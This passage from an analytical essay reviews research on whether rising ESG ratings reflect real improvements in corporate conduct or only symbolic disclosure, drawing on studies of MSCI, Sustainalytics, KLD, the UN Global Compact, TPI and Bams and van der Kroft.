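Asking companies for comments is a sensible way to catch mistakes, since Sustainalytics covers more than 20,000 companies and will certainly overlook some documents. A company that points to a policy it adopted years ago makes its score more accurate, though the rise is still a symbolic gain. But companies have much more reason to report mistakes that lower their scores than mistakes that raise them, so even if every comment is true, the corrections will push scores up on average.

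In October 2019, just after the study period, Sustainalytics changed its method to account for each company's exposure to ESG risks but kept the feedback step. According to work by Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon, cited by Cornaggia and Cornaggia, retail investors traded on the new ratings but mutual funds did not. Some companies whose share price fell as a result bought back their own shares, a response to the new method that involves neither documents nor conduct.

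### What managers say they do

Interviews can reveal what people inside the company thought they were doing, which the monthly scores cannot. Clementino and Perkins (2020), in *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?*, interviewed companies operating in Italy and found that some responded to being rated by conforming and others by resisting, and that either response could be active or passive. A company's response depended on whether its managers believed a better rating would bring material benefits and whether the changes suited its strategy. Clementino and Perkins conclude that their findings cast doubt on the claim that ratings improve companies' performance.

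The most common response was to publish more information on the rated topics in a format that suited the agencies, according to a summary of the study in The Fifth Estate's *After Juukan Gorge can anyone ever believe an ESG rating again*. Fewer companies changed their policies, practices or performance. Those that adopted new policies and acted on them were already working to meet the agencies' criteria. Most of the companies were utilities, which Cornaggia and Cornaggia left out, so the two studies found partly similar results in different industries. However, some of the interviewed companies did change their conduct, which would be hard to detect in an average across 300 companies.

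Slager and Gond interviewed 75 managers from 60 companies for *The Politics of Reactivity* and found that the most common response was to grumble. *Corporate Management of Environmental, Social, and Governance Ratings and Rating Divergence* (2026), a study of 13 listed German companies, identifies four types, including "Passive Receivers" and "Selective Engagers". If many companies do little about their ratings, a small average response like the one at Sustainalytics could come from a minority that respond a great deal.

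An interviewee who admits to reformatting the sustainability report to suit a rating agency has no obvious reason to make it up, although managers may describe their motives too favorably or complain about raters to excuse a poor score.

### Upgrades at MSCI

Journalists at Bloomberg read the reasons that MSCI gave for 155 upgrades between January 2020 and June 2021, all of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Bloomberg's *How to Get an ESG Rating Upgrade* (2021) lists reasons that MSCI cited as important at least once, including adopting a business ethics policy, surveying employees once a year, creating an ESG committee on the board and setting an emissions target. MSCI cited an actual cut in a company's total emissions as a key factor in only one of the 155 upgrades.

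Environmental factors made up 26% of the stated reasons for upgrades. Most of these concerned whether the company had enough water to keep operating, rather than whether it left enough for its neighbours. MSCI rates risks to the company itself, which partly explains why emission cuts were nearly absent. Some of the reasons were real results, such as lower staff turnover and better products. The reporters, whose employer also sells ESG ratings, examined only the stated reasons and did not test whether the companies' conduct had changed.

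In the main article of the same investigation, which Cornaggia and Cornaggia quote, the reporters concluded that as many as half of the companies had risen only by "surfing the wave" of changes that MSCI made to its method and weights. These companies did not even have to write a policy. If MSCI moves weight from a topic on which a company does badly to one on which it does well, the company's total rises while every raw score stays the same. A company's grades in two different years may therefore come from different formulas.

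The final grade also depends on people. Berg and co-researchers reconstructed MSCI's scoring process in "The Traffic Light Effect in ESG Ratings", a working paper summarised by MIT Sloan (2026). They concluded that committee reviews had altered the published ratings, possibly to spare investors the cost of adjusting their portfolios. Part of their evidence was that companies bunched near the thresholds between letter grades. MSCI (2026) replied that scores across about 9,000 companies now show no systematic bunching, and that it had dealt with earlier patterns by updating its published methods. This reply addresses the criticism of current ratings better than that of past ones.

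MSCI (2023) wrote that upgrades have outnumbered downgrades because companies under greater scrutiny "have been improving and disclosing more" of their practices. It also reported that the average company in every sector managed its environmental and social risks better in the year to February 2023. This may be true, but an upgrade alone doesn't show whether a company has improved or only disclosed more.

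## Whether higher scores go with better outcomes

Researchers can test whether a rise in a company's score reflects better conduct by comparing the score with records the company did not write, such as a regulator's list of fines or a record of chemical spills. Most of these studies cover environmental conduct, on which governments have collected figures for decades. They mainly compare companies with one another at a given time. Fewer follow scores and outcomes over the same years, which is necessary to detect scores that rise without an improvement in conduct.

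### What European companies claim and what they do

In *What you see is not what you get*, Kathan, Utz and colleagues (2025) studied 848 large European companies from 2015 to 2023. They distinguished "apparent" environmental performance, which is what a company says about its efforts, from "real" performance, which is its measurable impact. LSEG's ESG score had a correlation of 0.57 with apparent performance and −0.26 with real performance, so companies with higher scores tended to have slightly worse real performance. Average apparent performance rose by about 40% over the period, while average real performance stayed flat.

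What we can conclude from this depends on how Kathan and colleagues built the two measures. Research assistants first searched the web, campaign groups' sites and social media for accusations of greenwashing against every company in the STOXX Europe 600 share index in every year, and kept 417 cases. Four other researchers rated the severity of each case from 0% to 100%. Kathan and colleagues then chose 12 variables, assigned six to each measure, and weighted each variable by their estimate of how well it predicted the severity of the accusations.

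The six apparent variables are all items found in documents, such as an emissions target, partnerships with environmental groups, and policies on water and energy efficiency. The real variables are two figures for greenhouse gas emissions per unit of revenue, from the data firm Trucost, and four counts of news incidents, from RepRisk. The incidents concern misleading communications, suppliers, wasted energy and damage to landscapes.

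The apparent variables come from LSEG's own database. Two of them, the emissions target and the partnerships, were among the items that earned points for the water utility in LSEG's worked example. The correlation of 0.57 is therefore partly between a score and its own inputs. Using Bloomberg's ESG score instead of LSEG's gave a correlation of 0.38, which is probably fairer.

Judging by the coefficients, news counts carry about 87% of the real measure's weight and emissions 13%. Large companies have more news incidents because they have more sites where something can go wrong and more journalists watching them. ESG scores, however, are biased in favor of large companies, and at S&P Global this bias remains even after adjusting for emissions, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Mitigating Climate Change Through Green Investments*. Size could therefore produce a negative correlation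 between scores and real performance even if no company exaggerated anything.

Industry could do the same. LSEG compares each company with others in its industry, but Kathan and colleagues calculated their correlations across all industries together. The cleanest oil company in Europe may well have earned its high score and still have more emissions and more spills than any software firm. (They also describe reversing the incident counts so that a higher number is better, but they describe no such step for emissions. If they did not take it, heavy emitters counted as slightly better performers.)

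So the negative correlation is weak evidence that high scorers behave worse. Better scores may still go with better conduct among companies of the same size and industry, but simple correlations cannot show this.

The trend over time bears more directly on symbolic gains. Among companies that faced no accusation in a given year, the average LSEG score rose from 57 in 2015 to 67 in 2023, and Bloomberg's average rose too. Scores and claims rose together while the real measure stayed flat, as we would expect if symbolic gains were widespread. But emissions count for so little in the real measure that a substantial cut in them might hardly show. The measure stayed flat mostly because the number of reported incidents was fairly steady. LSEG's score is also a ranking, so a large European company can move up simply because LSEG adds companies that publish less.

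Greenwashing accusations were much more common among high scorers. They occurred in 17% of company-years (each company counted once per year) in the quarter of the sample with the highest LSEG scores, compared with 1.6% in the lowest quarter. Size matters here too, since more than half of the cases in the top quarter came from its largest companies. A company that says nothing about the environment also gives people little reason to accuse it of greenwashing. As Mirova points out, the true number of cases is almost certainly higher, because the searches could find only incidents reported online and favoured coverage in English.

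Outside scrutiny may also discourage companies from overstating their performance. Kathan and colleagues found that companies followed by more financial analysts had a smaller gap between apparent and real performance a year later, most clearly among smaller companies and in polluting industries. The Conference Board reports a similar pattern among more than 1,900 large companies worldwide, where those under greater scrutiny were less likely to disclose more than their performance justified.

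### Fines and disclosure in the United States

Official penalties depend less on journalists. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compares these penalties and Trucost's emissions figures with two sets of ESG scores, ASSET4 (the forerunner of LSEG's older score) and KLD (from an American rater whose data MSCI later took over). The penalties come from Violation Tracker, a database in which the non-profit Good Jobs First collects cases from more than 50 US federal agencies. Most of the cases concern workplace safety, employment, the environment or consumer protection.

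The study covered about 9,000 company-years and used fixed effects to compare each company with itself in other years. When a company published its direct carbon emissions, its ASSET4 score was 3.9 points higher than when it did not. A ten-point rise in Bloomberg's index of how much a company discloses went with a further 3.5-point rise in the score. The size of the emissions made little difference. If anything, scores were slightly higher when a company emitted more per unit of revenue, though the estimate was only marginally significant.

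Penalties made no detectable difference to scores either. A tenfold increase in a company's federal penalties went with an ASSET4 score 0.06 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 0.03 points, so this is better evidence of no effect than an insignificant result alone would be. KLD's scores were also clearly linked to disclosure but not to penalties.

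The fixed-effects analysis is close to a test for symbolic gains, because it examines what changes a company's score from year to year. It cannot show whether companies with consistently good legal records score higher than those with consistently bad ones, because the fixed effects remove lasting differences between companies. The violations database also dates each violation by the year of the penalty and includes only violations that an agency detected. The emissions data are even weaker, because only 20% of the North American companies in Trucost's database disclosed their emissions, and Trucost estimated emissions for many of the rest.

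A rater could reply that the fines were too small to affect a score of financial risk. That is reasonable, since the median penalty for breaking labour rules was under $20,000, but it doesn't help an investor who took the score as a sign that the company treats its workers well.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared 147 American funds that described themselves as ESG funds with 2,428 other funds from the same managers between 2010 and 2018. The ESG funds held companies with higher ESG scores. These companies were more likely to disclose their emissions, but they also had more violations of labour and environmental law. ESG funds with a "Low Carbon" label from the research firm Morningstar held companies whose direct emissions per unit of revenue were lower by about a fifth of the average, although this result was only marginally significant. Morningstar bases the label largely on emissions and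 exposure to fossil fuels, so some agreement between the label and emissions was to be expected.

### Recorded strengths and recorded concerns

If some parts of a score follow outcomes and others do not, it helps to test them separately. KLD's environmental ratings were well suited to this because they consisted of 14 yes-or-no items. Seven were "strengths", such as a notably strong pollution prevention programme, recycling and clean energy, and seven were "concerns", such as hazardous waste, substantial emissions and recent fines. Many researchers subtracted one total from the other to get a single score.

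*How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2008) compared these items with official US records of toxic emissions, environmental penalties, and major spills of oil or chemicals for 588 large companies between 1991 and 2003. The comparison allowed for company size, industry and year, which makes it more informative than a simple correlation.

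A company whose single score was one point lower, through one more concern or one fewer strength, had on average about twice the toxic emissions, and its penalties were 43% higher two years later. But when Chatterji and colleagues analyzed strengths and concerns separately, the concerns accounted for the whole relationship. One additional concern was associated with nearly three times the emissions, 69% higher penalties, and a 16.6% chance of a major spill, compared with an average of 14%. The total number of strengths had no large or statistically significant relationship with any of these outcomes.

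The single score did give investors information about a company's pollution. But a company could improve its score by adding a strength or removing a concern, and only the concerns were related to how much it polluted.

Individual strengths were little more closely linked to better outcomes. Pollution prevention should have been the most informative strength, but companies credited with it polluted only slightly less, and the difference was not statistically significant. Companies credited with beneficial products had higher emissions and more penalties than others of their size and industry. This need not be a contradiction, since a factory can make a useful product and still pollute. Records of pollution and penalties would also not measure how a cleaner product benefits the people who use it.

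KLD's concerns predicted emissions mainly because polluters tend to keep polluting. An extra concern was associated with nearly triple the emissions, but with only 33% higher emissions once Chatterji and colleagues accounted for a company's earlier emissions. A statistical model that included past emissions explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions, and adding all 14 of KLD's items raised this only to 83.2%. Anyone with access to the official records could have predicted a company's pollution almost as well without KLD.

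KLD also missed many of the worst cases, flagging only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest toxic emissions relative to sales for substantial emissions. It flagged 81% of the largest polluters in absolute terms, which again suggests that raters notice trouble more easily at big companies. The study covers only facilities in the United States, so a company that moved its most polluting work abroad would have looked cleaner in the official records than it was.

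KLD's ratings seem to have worked better on other topics. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity*, an article in *Business & Society*, found that KLD's diversity and governance ratings both measured past performance and predicted future performance. It also found signs that the ratings captured something about the quality of management that past performance did not fully explain. This is evidence against the idea that responsibility ratings are generally uninformative. The ratings may have worked better here because board membership is public, so the rater has less need to rely on policies instead.

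*Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that the companies with the most advanced environmental reporting and management tended to release more toxic substances and comply less well with the law. A chemical company has much more reason to build an environmental department than an insurance company does, and may have built it because of earlier trouble with regulators, so the finding does not show that environmental management causes pollution.

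### Joining the UN Global Compact

Companies can also gain credit by joining a voluntary programme such as the UN Global Compact. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive supporting ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It must then publish a yearly progress report. The Compact does not verify these reports, and it expels members only if they fail to file for several years.

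Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, asked whether joining the UN Global Compact changed how companies behaved. They followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and compared changes at the 42 that joined with changes at the others over the same years. They measured behavior by KLD's counts of strengths (up to nine) and concerns (up to 11) on the environment and human rights. After joining, members gained on average 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than non-members.

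Berliner and Prakash argue that strengths are easy to gain, since a company can get credit for a programme that achieves little, whereas removing a concern usually requires costly changes. They conclude that members took the easy steps and avoided the costly changes. Chatterji and colleagues' results support treating strengths and concerns differently, at least for the environment.

Even so, the outcome is a rating, not a measurement of harm. Members already had more strengths and more concerns than non-members before they joined. A company that expects a scandal has a good reason to join, and its concerns would then rise whatever the Compact did. To address this, Berliner and Prakash compared members with non-members of similar size, profit and industry, and they still found increases in both totals. But managers may expect trouble that doesn't show up in those figures.

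They also tried to isolate the effect of membership by using the number of similar companies that had already joined. This gave estimates three and a half to five times as large, which seems too large an effect to come from a letter and an annual report. Something else about those industries probably affected the estimates. There were only 42 members, so the evidence that joining makes conduct worse is weak, but none of their tests found a fall in concerns.

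Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. According to Berliner and Prakash, Bernhagen and Mitchell studied the world's 2,000 largest companies and found that members were more likely to have human rights policies. Mwangi, Rieth and Schmitz found that, among large car makers and utilities, members were more likely to report under a recognised standard. Both studies link membership to companies' policies and reports rather than to their conduct.

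The evidence is better for programmes with outside checks. Early members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did little to reduce pollution beyond what they would have done anyway. After the programme introduced outside monitoring in 2005, participants polluted less than non-participants, according to research cited by Berliner and Prakash.

### Climate management, climate targets and emissions

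The Transition Pathway Initiative gives companies separate climate assessments for "Management Quality" and "Carbon Performance", which seems to offer a direct comparison between management and results. The management assessment covers governance, disclosure and climate practices, and uses data from LSEG. In *State of the Corporate Transition 2025*, Amin, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) applied it to 2,000 of the highest-emitting listed companies, and the initiative had carbon assessments for 554.

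On management, most companies meet the easier requirements but not the harder ones. The average company was at level 3 out of 5, according to Down To Earth's *Publicly listed companies falling short on climate plans*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that more than 95% had a policy commitment to act on climate change, but only about 10% reached the top score. Only 2% had disclosed that their capital spending was in line with their long-term targets.

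A company meets both criteria by publishing something, so the drop from 95% to 2% does not measure the gap between words and conduct. Some of the other 98% may be spending heavily on cleaner equipment without having disclosed how this fits their targets, and a company that has disclosed such a plan may not follow it.

Carbon Performance assesses whether a company's targets are in line with the goals of the Paris climate agreement, according to LSE, the university that hosts the research centre. Despite its name, it does not measure emission cuts either, so a company can improve its result by announcing a more ambitious target. The Transition Pathway Initiative's *TPI Strategic Advisory Committee Reflection* reports that the share of companies aligned in the long term with limiting warming to 1.5°C rose from 9% in the 2020 assessment to 30% in the 2024 cycle. This may be a real advance in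 ambition, but it does not show that the share of companies cutting emissions fast enough has tripled.

The targets also leave much of the work until later. Sustainable Investor reported that only about a third of the 554 companies were in line with 1.5°C for 2027–28, and that 56% were not yet on course for even a "below 2°C" pathway by 2050. In *TPI Ltd. Chair's reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025*, David Russell (2025), who chairs the initiative, described a "disconnect" between companies' targets and the emission reductions they report.

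However, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Transition Planning as Core Economic Strategy* (2025) found that companies with more ambitious targets were more likely to cut emissions in line with 1.5°C between 2019 and 2024. This is compatible with Russell's observation, since most companies may fall short while the ambitious ones fall short less often. It suggests that targets carry useful information, and that a rater who gives credit for a demanding target is rewarding more than words.

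This result cannot show that the target caused the cuts, because an electricity company that already plans to close its coal plants can promise a large reduction without changing its plans. The alliance also found that only 17% of 1,260 major companies had a near-term target for their operational emissions in line with 1.5°C, so the encouraging result comes from a minority of companies.

The Transition Pathway Initiative announced in *Publication of updated TPI MQ data and upcoming fivefold expansion in 2026* (2025) that it would expand its management assessments fivefold from a base of about 2,000 companies. If it has kept to that plan, the assessments will soon cover about 10,000 companies, roughly 18 for each of the 554 with a carbon assessment.

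### How often scores rise without better outcomes

None of this research gives the share of rising scores that are symbolic gains, and that share can't be calculated from a correlation. For example, the correlation between LSEG's scores and real performance is −0.26. If both followed a bell curve, about 58% of the companies with above-average scores would be below average in real performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That 58% comes from comparing companies with one another at a given time, so it can't be used to estimate how often a rise in one company's score is symbolic.

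The correlation between companies' scores and their pollution does not show whether gains in scores are symbolic. If every company in an industry published the same set of policies and gained 20 points while nothing changed in its factories, every gain would be symbolic, but the correlation would stay the same. The correlation could also be zero without any symbolic gains, if scores and pollution were unrelated but neither had changed for ten years.

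To count the companies whose scores rise while their conduct does not improve, a researcher would need each company's change in score and change in outcome, over enough years for new policies to take effect. Raghunandan and Rajgopal come closest, because they compared each company with itself over time. But they estimated an average response, which could come from many companies gaining a few points by disclosing more or from a few companies gaining a lot.

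The available percentages measure narrower things than whether higher scores go with better outcomes. Companies were accused of greenwashing in 7% of company-years in the European sample and in 17% of the company-years with the highest scores. These figures count only accusations, so they omit companies that exaggerated without being noticed. KLD failed to flag about half of the companies that polluted most for their size, but that figure does not measure what happens when scores rise. Bloomberg's figures for MSCI do cover upgrades, but the reporters did not check what had happened to the upgraded companies' emissions.

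Together, the studies make it likely that companies often gain points for disclosure without a matching change in conduct, at least among large companies in Europe and the United States. They do not show that this explains most upgrades, or any particular percentage of them.

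## Whether commitments lead to later improvement

A company that publishes a safety policy this year may need several years to retrain its crews and replace its scaffolding. Until then, its score has risen but its injury rate has not fallen, so the gain looks symbolic even if the company is keeping its promise. Most comparisons of scores with conduct would miss the later improvement. Cornaggia and Cornaggia, for example, followed toxic releases for at most two years. If companies usually do catch up, raters who give points for policies are just recognizing improvements before they happen.

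### Talking first

Corporate communication researchers use the term "aspirational talk" for a company's descriptions of goals or ideals that it "cannot yet live up to" (Penttilä, *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*). In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that a difference between a company's words and actions on corporate social responsibility (CSR) is not necessarily bad. They see talk as a form of action, much as making a promise creates an obligation, and reject the usual assumption that talk about responsibility is superficial and only action counts. They therefore argue that talk can help bring about change even in a company that never fully lives up to it.

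Interviews give some idea of how commitments might lead to improvement. Lisa Koep interviewed corporate responsibility managers in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and found that public statements prompted action inside companies and made the companies answerable to outsiders, according to a summary by Emerald Publishing. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". Suppose a construction company announces that it will halve its injuries. A union can then quote the figure, and a site manager who wants money for better scaffolding can cite it in the budget meeting. The interviewees have a professional interest in believing that such statements matter, since many of them presumably help write the statements.

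Aspirational talk can also backfire. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, argues that employees notice grand statements and can see how far these are from daily practice. If managers just keep repeating the statements, the tension grows and employees disengage. The article argues that change instead requires "agonistic" rhetoric, which roughly means rhetoric that people can argue with.

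The theory of aspirational talk doesn't specify when a rater should stop giving a company credit for a target it keeps missing. A safety target may still be an aspiration after a company has missed it for one year, but after 15 years it looks much more like it is just for show.

### Why companies fall short

Whether a company is likely to catch up depends partly on why it fell behind. Crilly and colleagues chose their 17 multinationals in pairs and groups of three from the same industry, so that each group had at least one company that carried out its responsibility policies and one that largely did not. On paper there was little to choose between them. All 17 had an ethics code, mentioned social benefit in their mission statements and reported, at least in part, under the same international guidelines. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact. The one that had not joined was among the seven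 that carried out their policies most thoroughly. Five others did so unevenly, and five did very little. (The researchers picked the companies for this contrast, so the numbers do not show how common each type is.)

Some companies were "faking it" where outsiders could not easily see what went on inside them. Whether they did so also depended on what managers thought they had to gain. Managers at one food company mainly saw responsibility as a source of new business, and the company acted on its policies. Managers at its competitor mainly saw it as a way to reduce risks and costs, and the competitor did little.

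Crilly and colleagues asked campaigners, unions, regulators and others to rate companies, and compared their answers with a rating agency's scores to find out where faking was easiest. The outsiders were consistently too generous to banks and food companies, and explained their ratings by pointing to schemes such as the Global Compact, whose members monitor themselves. They were better informed about chemical companies, whose emissions data are public.

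Other companies were "muddling through". Their critics wanted different things, head office left local managers to work out a response, and the policy took hold in some places but not others. "We can't manage everything from the center," said an executive at a chemicals company. A company that is faking its commitment needs a reason to stop, but one that is muddling through may close the gap between its policy and its conduct if its managers agree on what the policy requires.

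This explanation leaves several questions open. Crilly and colleagues coded every company on four conditions, two about its industry and two about its managers. Two mining and extraction companies had identical codes on all four, yet one carried out its policies thoroughly and the other hardly at all. The researchers also used commercial responsibility ratings to select the companies, although they checked the ratings against interviews and internal documents. They did the interviews between late 2005 and early 2007, so they could not observe how many of the laggards later caught up.

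### One project, two conclusions

Dennis Bams and Bram van der Kroft have tracked promises and conduct at thousands of companies over a much longer period, and have drawn nearly opposite conclusions at different times. Their *Tilting the wrong firms?* (2022) studied 7,232 listed companies from 2003 to 2020. It reported that companies had not kept their promises even 15 years later, and that ratings were therefore "inflated". According to Maastricht University's *Companies do often not live up to their sustainable hallmark*, the two called this pattern a form of greenwashing in an article for a Dutch economics journal.

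Bams and van der Kroft (2026) published a new version of *Tilting the wrong firms?* in February, covering 9,130 companies in 77 countries up to 2022. They now find that companies' aspirations predict better performance over the following years, which they describe as "genuine improvements in sustainability rather than greenwashing".

The two versions measure promises and conduct in almost the same way. Both use 169 of the 466 variables in LSEG's database (called Refinitiv in 2022). Both put reports, policies, programmes and targets in one group, and measured results and controversies in another. The 2022 version calls these groups "promised" and "realized" performance, and the 2026 version calls them "aspirations" and "performance". The groups correspond fairly closely to document items and outcome items.

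Bams and van der Kroft then score each group without deciding how much any item matters. They compare every company with every other in its industry and year, using only the items that an accounting standards body considers relevant to that industry. One builder beats another if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. If the first has fewer injuries but the second has lower emissions, neither wins. A company's score is

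$$\text{score} = (\text{companies it beats}) - (\text{companies that beat it})$$

which they convert to a scale from 0 to 10. This avoids having to decide how many injuries are worth a tonne of carbon.

The findings about what ratings measure are the same across the versions. In the 2026 data, a company whose aspirations were one standard deviation higher had an MSCI rating 0.39 standard deviations higher. The figure was 0.55 for both FTSE and S&P, and 0.19 for Sustainalytics. Performance had little or no relation to the ratings, and where there was a relation, better performers usually scored slightly lower.

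These figures mostly reflect lasting differences between companies. When Bams and van der Kroft compare each company with itself in other years, and control for its size and for trends that all companies share, the same rise in aspirations goes with a rating only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher. Companies that publish a lot have much higher ratings than those that publish little, but a company that starts to publish more gains only a little on average. This suggests that symbolic gains at these four raters are common but small.

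### What changed between the versions

Both versions test whether companies keep their promises by relating a company's performance score to its aspiration scores from one year earlier, two years earlier, and so on. The table shows how much higher or lower the performance score was for each extra point in the previous year's aspiration score.

| Topic | 2022 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
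| All topics together | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Green investments | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Water use | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Sourcing of materials | −0.52 | 0.03 |
| Supply chain | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Business ethics | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Labour practices | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Employee health and safety | 0.01 | −0.01 |

In 2022, Bams and van der Kroft controlled only for a company's size and country, so their results mainly compare companies that promise a lot with those that promise little. The most important difference in 2026 is that they added fixed effects for each company and year, so the results show whether a company does better after raising its own aspirations.

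Companies with higher aspirations can perform worse than others even if each company improves after raising its aspirations. Suppose one builder has a long record of accidents and has responded with many policies, so it scores 8 for aspirations and 3 for performance. Another is small and careful, and scores 2 for aspirations and 6 for performance. Both raise their aspirations by one point, and a year later both perform half a point better. The first builder still has higher aspirations and worse performance than the second, but each performs better than it did before raising its aspirations.

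An investor choosing between the two builders needs the 2022 comparison, because the builder with the better policies has more accidents. The 2026 comparison is the better guide to whether commitments lead to improvement, because it excludes whatever already made the first builder dangerous.

The change in method probably explains much of the reversal, but the papers do not establish this. Neither version's main results include both comparisons on the same data. The sample also more than doubled, from 31,832 to 67,258 company-years, as LSEG added two more years and many smaller companies. The topics differ slightly, and the 2026 text does not discuss why its conclusion differs from the earlier one.

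The new version's summary statistics also appear to contain errors. Environmental management training is supposed to be a yes-or-no item, but its average went from 0.45 in 2022 to about 2.6 billion in 2026. Environmental partnerships and the environmental sourcing of materials have averages in the hundreds of millions. A few rows of the table may simply be mislabeled, but if the data themselves are wrong, the error affects the aspiration scores.

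### How bad the early results were

Bams and van der Kroft's most forceful argument against ratings in the 2022 version of their paper was a hypothetical portfolio that held only the best-rated tenth of companies in each industry. They reported that, compared with the market, this portfolio had 217% more controversies, 77% worse labour conditions and 40% higher emissions.

The detailed results are much less negative than the overall figures. Carbon dioxide emissions relative to company assets were 39% lower in the best-rated portfolio. The overall emissions figure is an average that also includes a yes-or-no item for certain air pollutants, which more than doubled. The figure for labour conditions is also an average. Accidents and deaths relative to assets did not differ significantly from the market, but the share of companies with a strike nearly tripled.

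The strikes and controversies in this comparison are yes-or-no items, which Bams and van der Kroft did not adjust for company size. Large companies are more likely to have both and tend to get better ratings. So the portfolio does not show that highly rated companies treat the climate or their workers worse than others of the same size, and the earlier conclusion was too harsh, at least on this point.

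### How good the later results are

The improvement in the 2026 version is small. If a company went from the lowest possible aspiration score to the highest, the estimate implies that its performance score the next year would be half a point higher on a ten-point scale.

It also depends heavily on the topic. Of the 14 topics, five show a significant positive link after one year, five show a significant negative link, and four show nothing. Health and safety is one of the negative ones, though the estimate is so close to zero that the sensible conclusion is that safety commitments made no difference. For the builder with the new safety policy, this is not encouraging. (Commitments made 11 to 13 years earlier did go with slightly better safety performance.)

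Green investments have by far the strongest link, but this may partly reflect how they are measured. The performance group covers this topic with two yes-or-no items, one for green buildings and one for environmental investments, and a third item for environmental spending relative to assets. A company that writes a fuller sustainability report can easily score higher on both aspirations and the yes-or-no items. Even real spending may not improve the environment, so the result is at most evidence of a smaller policy-practice gap.

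The timing is also odd. Bams and van der Kroft find that the link between commitments and later performance is strongest after one year, weakens each year, and is close to zero from the fifth year onwards. If companies need years to act on their commitments, the link should be stronger after five years than after one. Bams and van der Kroft suggest that companies have only recently begun to act on their commitments, so the old ones had no effect. That is possible, and one could test whether the one-year link has become stronger over time. But the same pattern would appear if companies that expand their reporting gain on both scores at about the same time.

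The results for supply chains look more like a slow transition. Companies that had raised their aspirations in the previous five years performed worse than usual, and companies that had done so seven to 13 years earlier performed better. This would fit a company starting to work on its suppliers when it has a problem and taking a decade to fix it. Bams and van der Kroft give this result little emphasis, which may be wise, since only companies that LSEG has followed for a long time can contribute to the estimates for distant years, and these are mostly large companies from rich countries.

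The results for greenhouse gases are the most convincing. The performance measure here is emissions relative to assets, which a company can't improve just by publishing a policy. Recent climate commitments also preceded better performance both when Bams and van der Kroft compared different companies and when they compared the same company over time. In 2022 they had already called this "a hopeful glance at the future". The World Benchmarking Alliance similarly found that companies with ambitious climate targets were more likely to cut emissions. The effect is small, however, and a company's emissions relative to its assets can fall because it has acquired more assets.

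Bams and van der Kroft also compared their scores with official American records, which do not depend on LSEG. Companies reported about 3% more pollution prevention activities at their factories for each extra point of aspirations, but their toxic releases relative to revenue were no lower. This looks like a means-ends gap, though the comparison does not cover later releases, which might still fall.

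### The case against greenwashing

Most of Bams and van der Kroft's further reasons for rejecting the greenwashing explanation concern investors. They classify signatories of the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment as sustainable investors. When these investors hold more of a company's shares, the company raises its aspirations the following year. They argue that a greenwashing company would make its claims before the investors arrived, to attract them.

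But the same paper finds that these investors hold more of a company when its aspirations are high, regardless of its performance. A company with such shareholders has good reason to keep making promises after they invest, so we can't tell from the order of events which companies are sincere.

Patents are better evidence because they cost money and require an invention. Among the companies that Bams and van der Kroft call "transitioning", those whose sustainable ownership was one standard deviation higher obtained about 7% more patents on technologies that limit climate change. The link was clearest in heavily polluting industries. This suggests that some real change happens at these companies. But the finding relates patents to who owns the shares, so it doesn't show whether companies that make bigger commitments go on to invent more.

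The term "transitioning" also includes companies that are not improving. Bams and van der Kroft apply it to any company whose performance is between the 20th and 80th percentiles of its industry, and to worse performers as long as their aspirations are not in the bottom fifth. A builder whose injury rate is average for its industry and has not changed in ten years would therefore qualify. The definition covers 74% of the sample.

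Together, the 2026 results give some support to the idea that corporate commitments on climate, and perhaps water, lead to better conduct, but little support to the same idea about safety, labour or ethics.

### When conduct catches up

Companies seem most likely to act on a commitment when they can do so quickly and cheaply. This is how Bams and van der Kroft explain the difference between green investments and emissions, since a company can start investing at once but often has to wait for old equipment to wear out before it can cut emissions. They also use it to explain why companies do better at finding greener suppliers than at changing the ones they have. The builder can buy new harnesses within a week but may need years to change how it plans its work at height. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will carry out the harder part of a commitment.

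Regulation can help, depending on what it requires. From 2017, an EU directive required large companies to report on their social and environmental conduct, but not to improve it. Bams and van der Kroft report that Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann found the directive raised companies' ratings and several kinds of commitment, with only weak evidence of better measured performance. By contrast, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had better results once it brought in outside monitoring.

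A reporting rule could weaken the incentive to improve if investors reward the report itself. The 2022 version compared German and Austrian companies, which the directive covered, with Swiss companies, which it did not. After the directive, the cost of capital was about one percentage point lower in Germany and Austria relative to Switzerland. Bams and van der Kroft treat this as a reward for inflated ratings, but most of the difference comes from an increase in Switzerland, which may have been unrelated to sustainability reports.

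Outside scrutiny probably matters too. In the 2026 version, commitments on emissions, which investors watch closely, were followed by more improvement than commitments on privacy or labour practices. Kathan and colleagues found a smaller gap between claims and conduct at companies that more analysts followed. But emissions are also easier to measure than most of the other topics, so the better results may reflect better data as well as more attention. The interviews with 17 multinationals cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers chose both good and bad performers in every industry.

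The interviews are more useful for understanding who inside a company is responsible for the policy. Crilly and colleagues describe two energy companies from southern Europe. One gave every department its own responsibilities for sustainability and linked most employees' pay to social performance, and it carried out its policies thoroughly. The other had a central responsibility office with little influence on the rest of the business, and its record was uneven. Linking pay to social performance was not essential, though. A food company with as good a record as the first did not do this for most managers' bonuses, but it had built its policies into purchasing and product development.

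One of the high-technology companies was among the worst of the 17. It had few targets, and its responsibility unit, part of the legal department, had little influence on strategy. Yet the lawyers had begun to work the policy into the company's operations. A rater counting policies would not have noticed this change, because the company had already published its policies.

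## How to detect decoupling

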